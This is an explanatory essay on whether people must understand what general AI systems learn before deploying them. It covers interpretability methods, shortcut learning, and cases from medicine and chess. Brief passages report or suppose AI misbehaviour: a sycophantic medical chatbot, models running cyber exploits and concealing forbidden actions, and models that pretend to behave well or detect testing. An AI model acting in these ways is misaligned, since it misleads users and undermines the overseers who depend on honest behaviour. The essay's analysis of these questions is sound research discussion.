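# Must We Understand What a General AI System Finds in Data Before Deploying It?

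## What does it mean for an AI system to find something in data, and for people to understand it?

General-purpose AI systems, such as the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, from summarising a document to writing software. Developers do not write the rules these systems follow, and people still understand their inner workings poorly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

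Researchers disagree about whether that is tolerable in a system that many people rely on. Some think nobody can safely release such a system without first finding out what it has learned. Others think that testing, monitoring and a good track record can provide most of the assurance needed, with examination of the model's internals as one more check. Interpretability is the field that studies what a trained model represents and computes internally, and develops the tools for finding out.

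### How a program comes to contain rules that nobody wrote

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, start from a model that predicts a person's salary from age and years of schooling. It might look like this, with salary in thousands of dollars:

salary = *a* × age + *b* × schooling

The numbers *a* and *b* are the model's weights, and learning means finding good values for them. If both start at 1, the model predicts 56 for a 40-year-old with 16 years of schooling. If that person earns 72, the prediction is 16 too low. A training procedure measures the error (usually as its square), works out which way to move each weight to reduce it, and moves each one a little. With a step size of 0.0001, *a* goes up by 0.0001 × 2 × 16 × 40, or 0.128, and *b* by about 0.051. The new prediction is roughly 62, which is about 10 too low. As the procedure repeats this over thousands of people,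 the weights settle at values that predict well on average.

A large language model learns in much the same way, except that it has billions of weights and its basic task is to predict the next fragment of a text. It is a deep neural network, meaning its input passes through many layers of simple arithmetic, each working on the results of the one before. The developer chooses the data, the architecture (how the layers fit together) and the objective (the error that training should reduce). Training then produces whatever rules happen to reduce the error. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

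In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei compares training an AI system to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which determine roughly where the plant grows but not its exact shape. Amodei admits this even though he runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and might have been expected to know what form its systems would take.

In the salary model, the gap between how the model computes and what it has found hardly matters, because *a* multiplies age and anyone can see what it is for. But in a deep network, each weight acts together with a vast number of others. People often call such a network a black box. Rudner and Toner think the phrase is not quite right, because researchers understand the arithmetic and can look up every number in it. But they can't connect those numbers to the things they care about, such as why the network mistook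 a cat for a dog.

### Activations and features

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. They change from one input to the next, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. Most attempts to look inside a model start with the activations.

Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron, a single unit in the network that produces one number for each word it processes. Suppose the number is large whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and that when a researcher raises or lowers it by hand, the model's output shifts towards or away from blue things. Then it is fair to conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. The researcher has to test the effect on output too, because a number could rise and fall with the word "blue" without affecting anything the model writes.

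Many real neurons respond strongly to several concepts that have no obvious connection, so researchers have turned to patterns spread over many neurons. A pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept or property is called a feature. However, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to search for features automatically, or natural language autoencoders to turn activations into ordinary prose.

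### What a model can find

A model has "found" a pattern when training has set its weights so that its output depends on that pattern, whether or not anything like noticing is involved.

Sometimes the pattern is a real regularity in the world. Writers close the brackets they open, so a network predicts text better if it tracks the open ones. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2015 and 2016, researchers inspected the neurons of language networks by hand and found some that had learned, without being told to, to track brackets, quotation marks and line length.

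Sometimes an AI system finds a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned their location. At least three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data favoured shape, the rule people had in mind.

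The line between a shortcut and a true regularity is not sharp. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network that relies on grass to recognise a cow has learned something true, but it will still fail on a cow at the beach. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network for detecting pneumonia that could recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and that got reasonably good results by combining this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. The rates were real, but they didn't help with scans from a hospital the network had not seen before. Whether a cue counts as a shortcut therefore depends on where the network is used, and relying on grass might work for years on a dairy farm.

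A disposition, by contrast, is a tendency to act in a certain way, and is neither true nor false. Barez and colleagues imagine a medical chatbot whose user reports passing out for a few seconds that morning. The chatbot recommends going to the hospital, but when the user replies that this is overreacting and that it's probably just stress, the chatbot agrees. The fault is a habit of giving way to the user, which researchers call sycophancy. What the model has learned about fainting may be correct, so a medical exam would probably not reveal the problem, and training on a better medical textbook would not obviously fix it.

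A model's weights encode regularities, shortcuts and dispositions together, with no labels to tell them apart. But people can examine a discovery that appears in the model's output without examining the weights. If a model writes out a proof of a theorem, a mathematician or a proof-checking program can go through it line by line. Someone can understand the proof completely without learning anything more about how the system that wrote it works.

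Many scientific uses of AI fall between these cases. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a network may go straight from observations to correct predictions without stating any underlying theory. Anyone can check the predictions against an experiment, but the regularity that makes them correct stays in the weights until someone extracts it. The paper treats prediction as necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding.

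### Three grades of understanding

Imagine a bank that uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans on the basis of income, debts, payment history and postcode.

The lowest grade of understanding is being able to predict what a model will do. A loan officer who has watched a model make ten thousand decisions may be able to guess the next one nearly every time. This ability is worth having, but it is based only on the applications the officer has seen, and an applicant unlike any of them could produce a surprise. Guessing correctly also doesn't tell the officer why the model turned someone down.

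An analyst might instead find out which information the model uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes two common tools for this. LIME makes many small changes to a single application and fits a simple linear model to the resulting decisions. SHAP, which borrows from game theory, compares many combinations of inputs to estimate how much each input contributes. Suppose these tools show that the postcode strongly affects the decisions. The analyst has learned something the officer did not know, but may well be worse than the officer at predicting the model's decisions.

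Knowing the mechanism means knowing what the network does with the postcode. The network might use it to estimate house prices, and so what the bank could recover if the borrower stopped paying, or it might use it as a proxy for ethnicity. The importance score could be the same in both cases, though the second might lead to a court case against the bank. Amodei notes that the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable, and that this keeps opaque models out of mortgage lending.

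People can easily mistake the middle grade for the highest. Researchers often train a small classifier, known as a probe, to read some property off a network's activations. A probe might recover applicants' ethnicity from the loan model's activations even though the form never asked for it. That would show that the information is present but not that any decision depends on it, a distinction that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* stresses. To find out whether decisions depend on it, researchers have to suppress the pattern, run the same applications again and see whether the decisions change. Barez and colleagues include causal tests of this kind in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to explain behaviour by identifying a network's internal parts and how they interact.

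Someone who knows a mechanism may still lack the lower grades of understanding. An engineer could trace one route by which the postcode affects the network's decision, confirm it by intervention, and still predict its decisions badly because the network contains several other routes that nobody has traced. Barez and colleagues list this sort of incompleteness among the main limits of the work.

A good answer to "how does it work?" also depends on who is asking. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) takes an example from David Marr, who wrote about how to explain the mind. One person might explain bird flight by aerodynamics and lift, while another might explain it by feathers, muscles and bones. Similarly, a list of every multiplication in the loan model would be accurate but useless to the bank.

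In practice the grades depend on one another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls a sharp split between behaviour and mechanism misleading at best, because the search for a mechanism typically begins with a careful description of the behaviour to be explained. For example, people would look for the postcode route only after noticing some odd refusals.

### Checks from outside and inside

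Methods for examining a model also differ in the access they need. A black-box method uses only the model's inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes black-box access as letting an auditor design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. A language model's outputs often include a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) counts reading the chain of thought as a black-box method too, because it is text the model has produced.

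A white-box method uses a model's weights or activations. An auditor with full white-box access can read both, calculate how small changes to them would affect the output (the same calculation used in training), and train the model further to see whether dormant abilities appear. Casper and colleagues recognise degrees of grey-box access between black-box and white-box. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results, which can be very informative without any contact with the model.

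White-box access and deep understanding don't always occur together. LIME and SHAP can work from queries alone, so an outsider can learn a good deal about which inputs the loan model uses by changing the postcode and resubmitting the form. An auditor can use a model's weights to find many inputs that make it fail without learning what causes the failures.

### Necessary, sufficient, useful

Deploying a system means letting people or other software rely on it for real work. In this dispute, a deployment is safe when the people responsible have good grounds to think the risk of serious harm is acceptably low. The grounds matter because a company that releases a model it has barely examined may avoid an accident only by luck.

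Understanding is *necessary* for safe deployment if nobody can have well-grounded trust in a system without understanding it. A single convincing case of such trust in a system that nobody understands would refute the claim, at least for systems of that kind. The claim also depends on what level of understanding it requires. Almost everyone would agree that a bank should be able to predict roughly what its loan model will do, but people disagree about how much of the model's mechanism anyone needs to know.

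Understanding is *sufficient* if it provides good grounds by itself. This is a demanding standard, because the bank could know exactly how its model discriminates and run it anyway. Even if the bank tried to repair the model, it might fail, since Barez and colleagues note that finding and confirming a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

Understanding is *useful* if it makes the grounds better than other evidence would, or cheaper to obtain. This is the most modest of the claims, but it still requires a comparison. If an ordinary test would have caught the same fault for less money, the tool that found it inside the model has added little. Barez and colleagues consider it largely untested whether mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, and for each method they ask whether people could do the same safety work just as well without it.

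The answers may differ between deployments, even for the same model, partly because the stakes differ. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), ties the potential harm from an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to how much access it has and the stakes of its task. Autonomy also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when AI agents act by themselves, people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage. Some outputs are also much easier to check than others. If a model writes proofs for a proof checker, it could use many shortcuts and flawed methods, and the checker would still reject every faulty proof. If the same model ran a hospital's computer network, it might do harm before anyone checked its actions.

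## Why might understanding be required before deployment?

The argument for looking inside a general AI system before releasing it fits into four lines:

1. A general system trained on most of what people have written and recorded will learn things its designers did not anticipate.
2. Some of those things could cause serious harm once people rely on the system.
3. Tests of the system's behaviour cannot rule those things out.
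4. So people must see what the system has learned before they deploy it.

Line 4 does not follow from the first three alone. A defender must also claim that examining the system's internals can settle what tests leave open, and that no other safeguard, such as monitoring the system or limiting what it may do, would keep the risk acceptably low. Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher, rejects the second claim. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* quotes him as calling interpretability "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour, and reports his view that it matters most when combined with filters, verifiers and human-centred design.

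### What evidence the premises need

Supporting premise 1 requires documented cases of general systems learning things that surprised their builders. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 passage in which Elhage and colleagues wrote that creators and users "routinely discover model capabilities" they had not known about, even years after training. But a surprise may be harmless, as when a model works out an unexpected way to tell dog breeds apart.

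Premise 2 therefore holds only if something the system learns can lead to actual harm. That might be knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, or a disposition, such as a tendency to deceive. In an April 2025 essay, Amodei said that models showed unexpected behaviours, but none that had become a major concern, and he sympathised both with people who found the theoretical case for power-seeking AI compelling and with people who found it laughable. The evidence has grown since then. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Each incident still needs an investigation, because the cause may lie in the instructions or the set-up rather than in anything the model learned in training.

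The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and whether that premise holds depends largely on what "rule out" means. If it means proving that a harmful behaviour will never occur, no finite set of tests can do it, but engineers don't require such proof for bridges either. If it means making serious harm unlikely enough, we need evidence of how often systems that pass good tests go on to do harm, and how far additional testing would lower that rate.

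Amodei gives two reasons for expecting tests to fall short. First, users can trick a model into giving up dangerous information in a huge number of ways, and developers can only discover these by trying them. Second, he says testing a model for deceit is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may teach you something but is obviously unreliable. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

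The unstated claim about looking inside a model holds only if the tools can find faults in the most capable models that outside tests miss, without raising so many false alarms that nobody can act on the results.

### Two cues that always agree

A model can pass every test and still have learned the wrong thing. Suppose a company trains a model to flag fraudulent invoices, using 10,000 past cases. In every fraud, the bank account on the invoice differed from the one on file, and the invoice arrived at night. Every legitimate invoice had the right account and arrived during the day. The company wants the model to flag invoices by the account, not the arrival time.

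Let *a* be +1 if the account is wrong and −1 if it is right, and let *t* be +1 for night and −1 for day. The model computes

score = *w* × *a* + *v* × *t*

and flags the invoice if the score is above zero. In the training data *a* and *t* are always equal, so the score is just (*w* + *v*) × *a*. A model with *w* = 1 and *v* = 0 gets every case right using the account alone. A model with *w* = 0 and *v* = 1 gets every case right using the time alone. And training cannot choose between them. As in the salary model, each step moves a weight in proportion to its input, and since the two inputs are equal, the two weights always move by the same amount. The difference *w* − *v* stays at whatever it was before training began.

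After deployment, the cues disagree in 5% of cases, because some honest suppliers live in other time zones and some thieves work during the day. In those cases *t* = −*a*, and the score becomes (*w* − *v*) × *a*. Whether the model is right then depends on *w* − *v*, which training never changed. The model gets everything right if *w* is larger than *v*, but if *v* is larger, it gets all of these cases wrong, which is 500 out of every 10,000 invoices.

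Holding back some of the original cases as a test, or collecting more like them, would not have helped, because the cues agree in those cases too. The training cases came from a different mix than the later ones. If the mix had been the same, the chance of finding no disagreement in 10,000 cases would have been 0.95 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 10²²³.

An analyst who looked inside the model could check whether it relied on the arrival time before a single odd invoice turned up. In a model this small, the analyst could read off *w* and *v*. In a deep network, the analyst could run the same suppression test on the arrival time as on ethnicity in the loan model. An analyst going through the features with the most influence on the flags might even come across the arrival time without having suspected it.

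However, the tools can mislead. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have therefore learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon.) So an analyst who believes the model uses the arrival time would want to check that it does.

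The company could test the model without looking inside it, by taking 100 honest daytime invoices, changing only the arrival time to 3 a.m., and resubmitting them. The model would flag none of them if it relies on the account and all 100 if it relies on the time. A trial run might also expose the problem if someone checked the decisions by hand. If each new invoice has a 5% chance of containing conflicting cues, 59 invoices give a 95% chance of at least one conflict. But if the cues conflicted only once in a million cases, the trial would need about three million invoices for the same chance.

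The test with altered times works only if someone thinks to write it. That is easy enough for invoices, but nobody can list all the cues that might be used by a system trained on a large part of everything people have written. Examining the system's internals is most useful in that case.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) applies much the same reasoning to a model's aims. A model that behaves well even on very hard tests, including some that tempt it to misbehave, might be well-behaved or might be pretending, and passing the tests doesn't show which. Anthropic thought that telling the two apart seemed "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability." This strong claim depends on a deceptive model hardly ever slipping up. If the model had just a 1% chance of giving itself away on each test, and the tests were independent, its chance of getting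 through 1,000 of them would be about 1 in 23,000.

### Wiener: understanding that comes too late

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised a version of the worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main evidence was a checkers program that reviewed past games and adjusted how much weight it gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. Wiener thought that such methods took away the designer's "effective understanding" of many of the steps by which the machine reached its conclusions.

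He allowed that people might be able to understand any machine sooner or later, but he worried about the delay. A machine might finish its task long before anyone had worked out how it operated, and criticism would then come too late to prevent a disaster. He compared this to a car hitting a wall before the driver can react. He wrote that people's understanding of their machines should develop at the same pace as the machines' performance.

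He also thought the power to intervene wasn't enough. Patients with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles, but they fall over because they can't sense what position their bodies are in. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to people who don't know when to press it.

Wiener's remedy was different from the one in line 4. He thought that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to interfere once it has started, they should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He imagined a military machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules, which might win on points at the cost of national survival. The fault in that example is in rules that people wrote, and they could find it by reading them. Because his warning is about machines that people can't interrupt, it applies with much less force to a model that recommends which invoices to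 refuse and waits for a clerk to decide than to one that moves the money itself.

### Olah: a second chance before release

By 2019 researchers had made some progress in seeing what networks learn. Chris Olah, who then led OpenAI's Clarity team, thought developers could use this work to inspect a system before releasing it. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) is the fullest account of his views at the time. Hubinger, another researcher, warned that it was his own interpretation, but Olah commented on the post that it was "pretty accurate".

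The benefit Olah ranked highest was a "mulligan", a golf term for a free second shot. Before deployment, developers would use every interpretability tool they had to check what the model had learned. If they found a dangerous stand-in for what they wanted, they could throw the model out and train another. Hubinger expected this to help a good deal as long as the model wasn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

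Olah's team wanted such audits to catch problems reliably, so they measured their progress with a game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it classified any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then had to work out what had changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. That restriction makes the game a fair test of the tools alone, but a real auditor would look at the mistakes too.

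A more radical idea was "microscope AI". Developers would train a model only to make predictions, never let it act in the world, and study its internals to find out what it had learned. People would then use that knowledge instead of the model. This approach requires understanding because understanding is all it produces. But Olah agreed that microscopes probably couldn't compete with systems that act. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post about a year later, used the game of Go as a test case. Strong Go programs had changed how people played, but as far as he knew, players had learned from the programs' moves and win estimates, and nobody had extracted new Go knowledge from the networks' internals.

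Olah also had a theory about how the difficulty of interpreting models changes as they become more capable. He thought very simple models are easy to interpret, while somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. He expected the concepts to become clearer as models approach human ability, then increasingly alien beyond that point. His evidence was that stronger image classifiers had proved easier to interpret than weaker ones, which Filan didn't find convincing. If Olah was right, interpretation would become harder again in the systems that people most want to understand, although he hoped that people could still make sense of the alien concepts with enough effort.

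### Amodei: a race against the models

Amodei came closer to calling understanding a requirement. His comparison with growing a plant builds on Olah's saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He expected that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist by 2026 or 2027. Because such systems would be central to the economy and national security and would act with great autonomy, he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work." Anthropic's goal was to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

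Amodei stops short of claiming that understanding is strictly necessary. People who partly understand a system are not totally ignorant of it, and a tool that detects most problems will miss some. He also writes that the race between interpretability and AI capabilities is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance in interpretability improves the chances of things going well. He didn't want governments to make companies scan their models' internals yet, since it was unclear what such a law should require, but he wanted companies to disclose how they test their models, including how they use interpretability. He adds in a footnote that interpretability is not the only way to reduce the risk.

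Part of the reason may be that he doubted anyone would wait. He compared slowing down AI companies to trying to stop a freight train with your toe. He was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, but the powerful systems might arrive years earlier. If developers are going to deploy them anyway, the practical question is how much people will understand by then. He hoped that export controls on chips might add a year or two to the time available.

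Amodei's essay also gives a reason to look inside a model that applies even if outside tests are good. He compares interpretability to the questions a researcher holds back from training to test a model fairly. Training may reward a model for appearing well-behaved, so developers need some evidence unaffected by training. Interpretability tools can provide it only if developers hesitate to train on what the tools show and avoid consulting them too often while adjusting a single model. This conflicts somewhat with another of Olah's hopes, which was to use interpretability to give a model feedback on how it reached its answers. Hubinger noted the danger that a model trained this way might only look transparent.

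### How strong a requirement?

The strongest form of the requirement would forbid deploying any general system without fully understanding it, which would rule out every such system now in use. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the researchers had found at most 3%, and full understanding would also require learning how the features work together.

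Since then, leading teams have turned to other goals. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, and now puts more of its effort into work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team, which includes Neel Nanda, a prominent sceptic about relying on interpretability alone, announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Requiring full understanding would delay deployment for a long time. It also seems to be more than safety requires, since much of what a model has learned, such as how to rhyme, has little to do with serious harm.

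A weaker requirement would apply only to very capable systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues that people must understand highly advanced systems before they reach human-level general capabilities, especially if people want to trust them when the stakes are high. This would exempt today's simpler uses and concentrate effort where mistakes would do the most harm. But it is hard to say which systems should count as very capable, because a model may be far better than people at breaking into computers while still making elementary mistakes elsewhere. Olah's theory also suggests that much of what people learn from less capable models may not carry over to the alien concepts in more capable ones.

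The requirement might also depend on how hard it is to give a model the right aims. *Transparency and AGI safety* (2021) expects advanced AI to go fairly well by default, but calls transparency "broadly useful, if not necessary" for making sure a model's aims match the ones its developers trained it to have.

Another weaker version requires understanding only what bears on safety. The computer scientist Been Kim defends something like this in Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019). She notes that people can use a tool to cut down a tree without knowing exactly how it works, and asks whether they can understand an AI system well enough to use it safely. A doctor using a model to diagnose cancer, for example, would want to know that it isn't relying on a random correlation in the data, but might not care about the rest. For a more capable system, people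 might also need to know whether it deceives them or has learned how to make weapons.

This is the most practical of the versions, but it has two difficulties. The first premise was that general systems learn things nobody anticipated, and an unanticipated danger will not be on anyone's list. Showing that a property is absent is also much harder than showing that it is present. Auditors who find no mechanism for deceiving users still need some reason to believe that the parts of the model they haven't examined don't contain one, and the more certain they want to be, the more of the model they must understand.

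## What have AI systems found that their designers did not expect?

Much of the best evidence that AI systems learn things nobody anticipated comes from narrow systems that learned from hospital records, X-rays or games of chess. Researchers traced these surprises to their sources, or at least tried to. A general system learns from far more varied data, so it has more chances to surprise people, but each surprise is harder to trace.

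### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients. Logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted factors much as the salary model does, reached 0.77. (AUC, or area under the curve, is here the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.) The project still chose logistic regression for use on real patients.

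The reason came from another system in the same project, which was less accurate than the networks but produced rules that people could read. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

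Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die if they get intensive care and 25% die if they are sent home. A model trained on the hospital's records learns the 5% rate. Because that is well below the death rate of about 11% in one of the project's datasets, the model ranks asthmatic patients as low-risk. The hospital follows the model and sends them home, where 25% of them die, because the 5% rate applied only to patients who got intensive care. As with the invoices, testing on held-back records would not have exposed the problem, since the asthmatic patients in them had also had intensive care. A model that had learned the rule would even have scored slightly better than one that hadn't.

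The researchers knew several ways to stop a network from making this mistake, such as removing asthma from its inputs, but they worried about similar mistakes they didn't know of. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also got more intensive treatment, and the network had learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could find the weight on asthma and change it from negative to positive.

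The researchers inferred that the networks must have learned the asthma rule, because a weaker system had learned it from the same data. Nobody looked inside the networks to confirm this. The researchers could also have checked from outside, by changing "asthma" to "no asthma" in a patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk went up. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reused has 46 facts about each patient, so a team with enough time could have tested each one this way. But some mistakes might have appeared only when two facts occurred together, and there are 1,035 possible pairs. Doctors would also have had to judge which results were medically absurd.

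Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed that dataset of 14,199 patients with a model that people can read. The model has a graph for each fact about a patient, showing how it raises or lowers the risk of death, and charts for ten pairs of facts. Its prediction is based on the sum of their effects. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old networks had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model was little or no less accurate than they were. One of its graphs showed the asthma pattern again. Two others showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, and the researchers suspected the same cause, earlier or more aggressive care. So the project had good reason to fear other hidden mistakes.

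This is probably the best case for insisting on a model that people can read. But it depends on inputs that already have names. A small X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 50,000 numbers, and a doctor would learn nothing from a graph of how pixel 31,407 affects the risk.

### Race in X-rays

Neural networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists generally believe nobody can do. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, suspected this was possible because earlier studies had found that diagnostic models made more mistakes for some racial groups than for others, even when the models saw only the image. They trained standard image networks to predict the race that patients had reported, using three large collections of chest X-rays. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 on new images from the same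 collection and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from a different one. Networks could also predict race from CT scans and mammograms, though somewhat less well.

The researchers then tried to find out what the networks were using. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together reached only 0.65. The networks also did well on X-rays of healthy people, and on images after the researchers had removed the information about bone density.

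The researchers could not trace the result to a particular part of the image either. They divided each image into nine squares and found that removing any one of them made little difference, while the networks usually did almost as well with a single square as with the whole image. When the researchers covered the regions that saliency maps marked as having the most effect on a network's output, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The networks still performed well after the researchers filtered out so much of the coarse structure that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were looking at an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature that explained the result.

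They had trained these networks to predict race, so the experiment showed that the images contain information about race, but not that a diagnostic model uses it. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), came closer to testing whether a diagnostic model does. The team took a network trained only to detect disease, froze its weights, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its activations. For Black patients the AUC was 0.86. But this was a probe, like the one for ethnicity in the loan model, so it doesn't show that race affected any diagnosis.

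Later work makes the worry about diagnosis seem smaller but doesn't remove it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) summarises a study by Ben Glocker and colleagues that found about as much racial information in diagnostic networks as in a network trained on ordinary photographs. So learning to diagnose disease probably isn't the source of that information.

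Researchers have also found some of the causes. Sutariya and Petersen report that a model can predict race from only the number of pixels of each shade of grey, which doesn't describe anatomy. They also report that technical settings, including the direction from which the machine takes the picture, contribute a good deal.

In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a system of AI models to compare two sets of X-rays and describe the differences in words. They gave it X-rays of patients whom a network had classified as White or Asian with more than 95% confidence. Many of the differences it listed concerned medical procedures, such as exactly where the tip of an implanted tube ended, or how often the reports called the lungs normal. The researchers concluded that non-biological factors largely explain how networks predict race. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the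 system ranked the right difference first for only 47% of the pairs in their own benchmark, and a difference between two sets of images isn't necessarily the one the network relies on. Gichoya and colleagues had found that networks could still predict race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, so variation between hospitals can't be the whole explanation.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasound videos, even at a new hospital. They predicted race less well, and those predictions did not carry over reliably. The race predictions seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations. The cues that networks use to predict race may therefore vary from one kind of image to another.

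A hospital can measure the harm without knowing which cue a model uses. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals that record race. Within each hospital, no model was significantly worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones in any racial group. But when every group had the same cut-off score for a positive result, the false-alarm rate differed significantly between groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gap in those models was 12 extra false alarms per 100 healthy images at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

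Both findings can be true at once. If everyone in one group, sick or healthy, gets a score 0.1 higher than a similar patient in another group, the model still ranks sick above healthy equally well in both groups, but more of the healthy people in the higher-scoring group end up above the cut-off. The hospital might be able to reduce the gap by adjusting the cut-off, without retraining or understanding the network, although Lotfinia and colleagues did not test a remedy. They found the same pattern when they used an image network with random weights and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. Searching the network for a learned "race feature" could therefore easily have failed to explain the false alarms.

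However, checks on outcomes have to continue after a model is moved to a new setting. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models corrected to be fair on their original data did not stay consistently fair on data from elsewhere.

### Chess ideas from inside a network

Doctors could uncover the asthma rule by reading a simpler model, but in chess, researchers started from the network itself. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (2025) asked whether AlphaZero had ideas about chess that people lacked, and whether people could learn them.

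The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from the inferior lines it had considered. They treated each direction as a candidate concept. To check whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tested whether the weaker version chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To check whether it was new, they compared AlphaZero's games with games between strong human players and kept the concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's play.

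Four top grandmasters then worked through positions illustrating the surviving concepts. They first chose their own moves, then saw AlphaZero's, and finally tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. Four players are too few to show how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from practice or getting used to AlphaZero's style. Because the researchers taught by example, a grandmaster might also have learned to find the right move without being able to explain the concept.

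Even so, this is what Olah hoped a "microscope" could do, and it partly answers Filan's complaint that players had learned from the moves of Go programs but not from their internals. The researchers needed AlphaZero's activations to find out which positions to teach. Without them, the players could still have studied AlphaZero's games, but they would have had to guess which of its thousands of surprising moves shared an idea.

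### Personal details in ordinary data

Chest X-rays can reveal a patient's race, though that may seem unlikely. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

Language models do something similar with text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues had several models read real Reddit comments and guess details such as the writer's location, sex and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right about 95% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, the writer never mentions a city but describes waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers associate with Melbourne.

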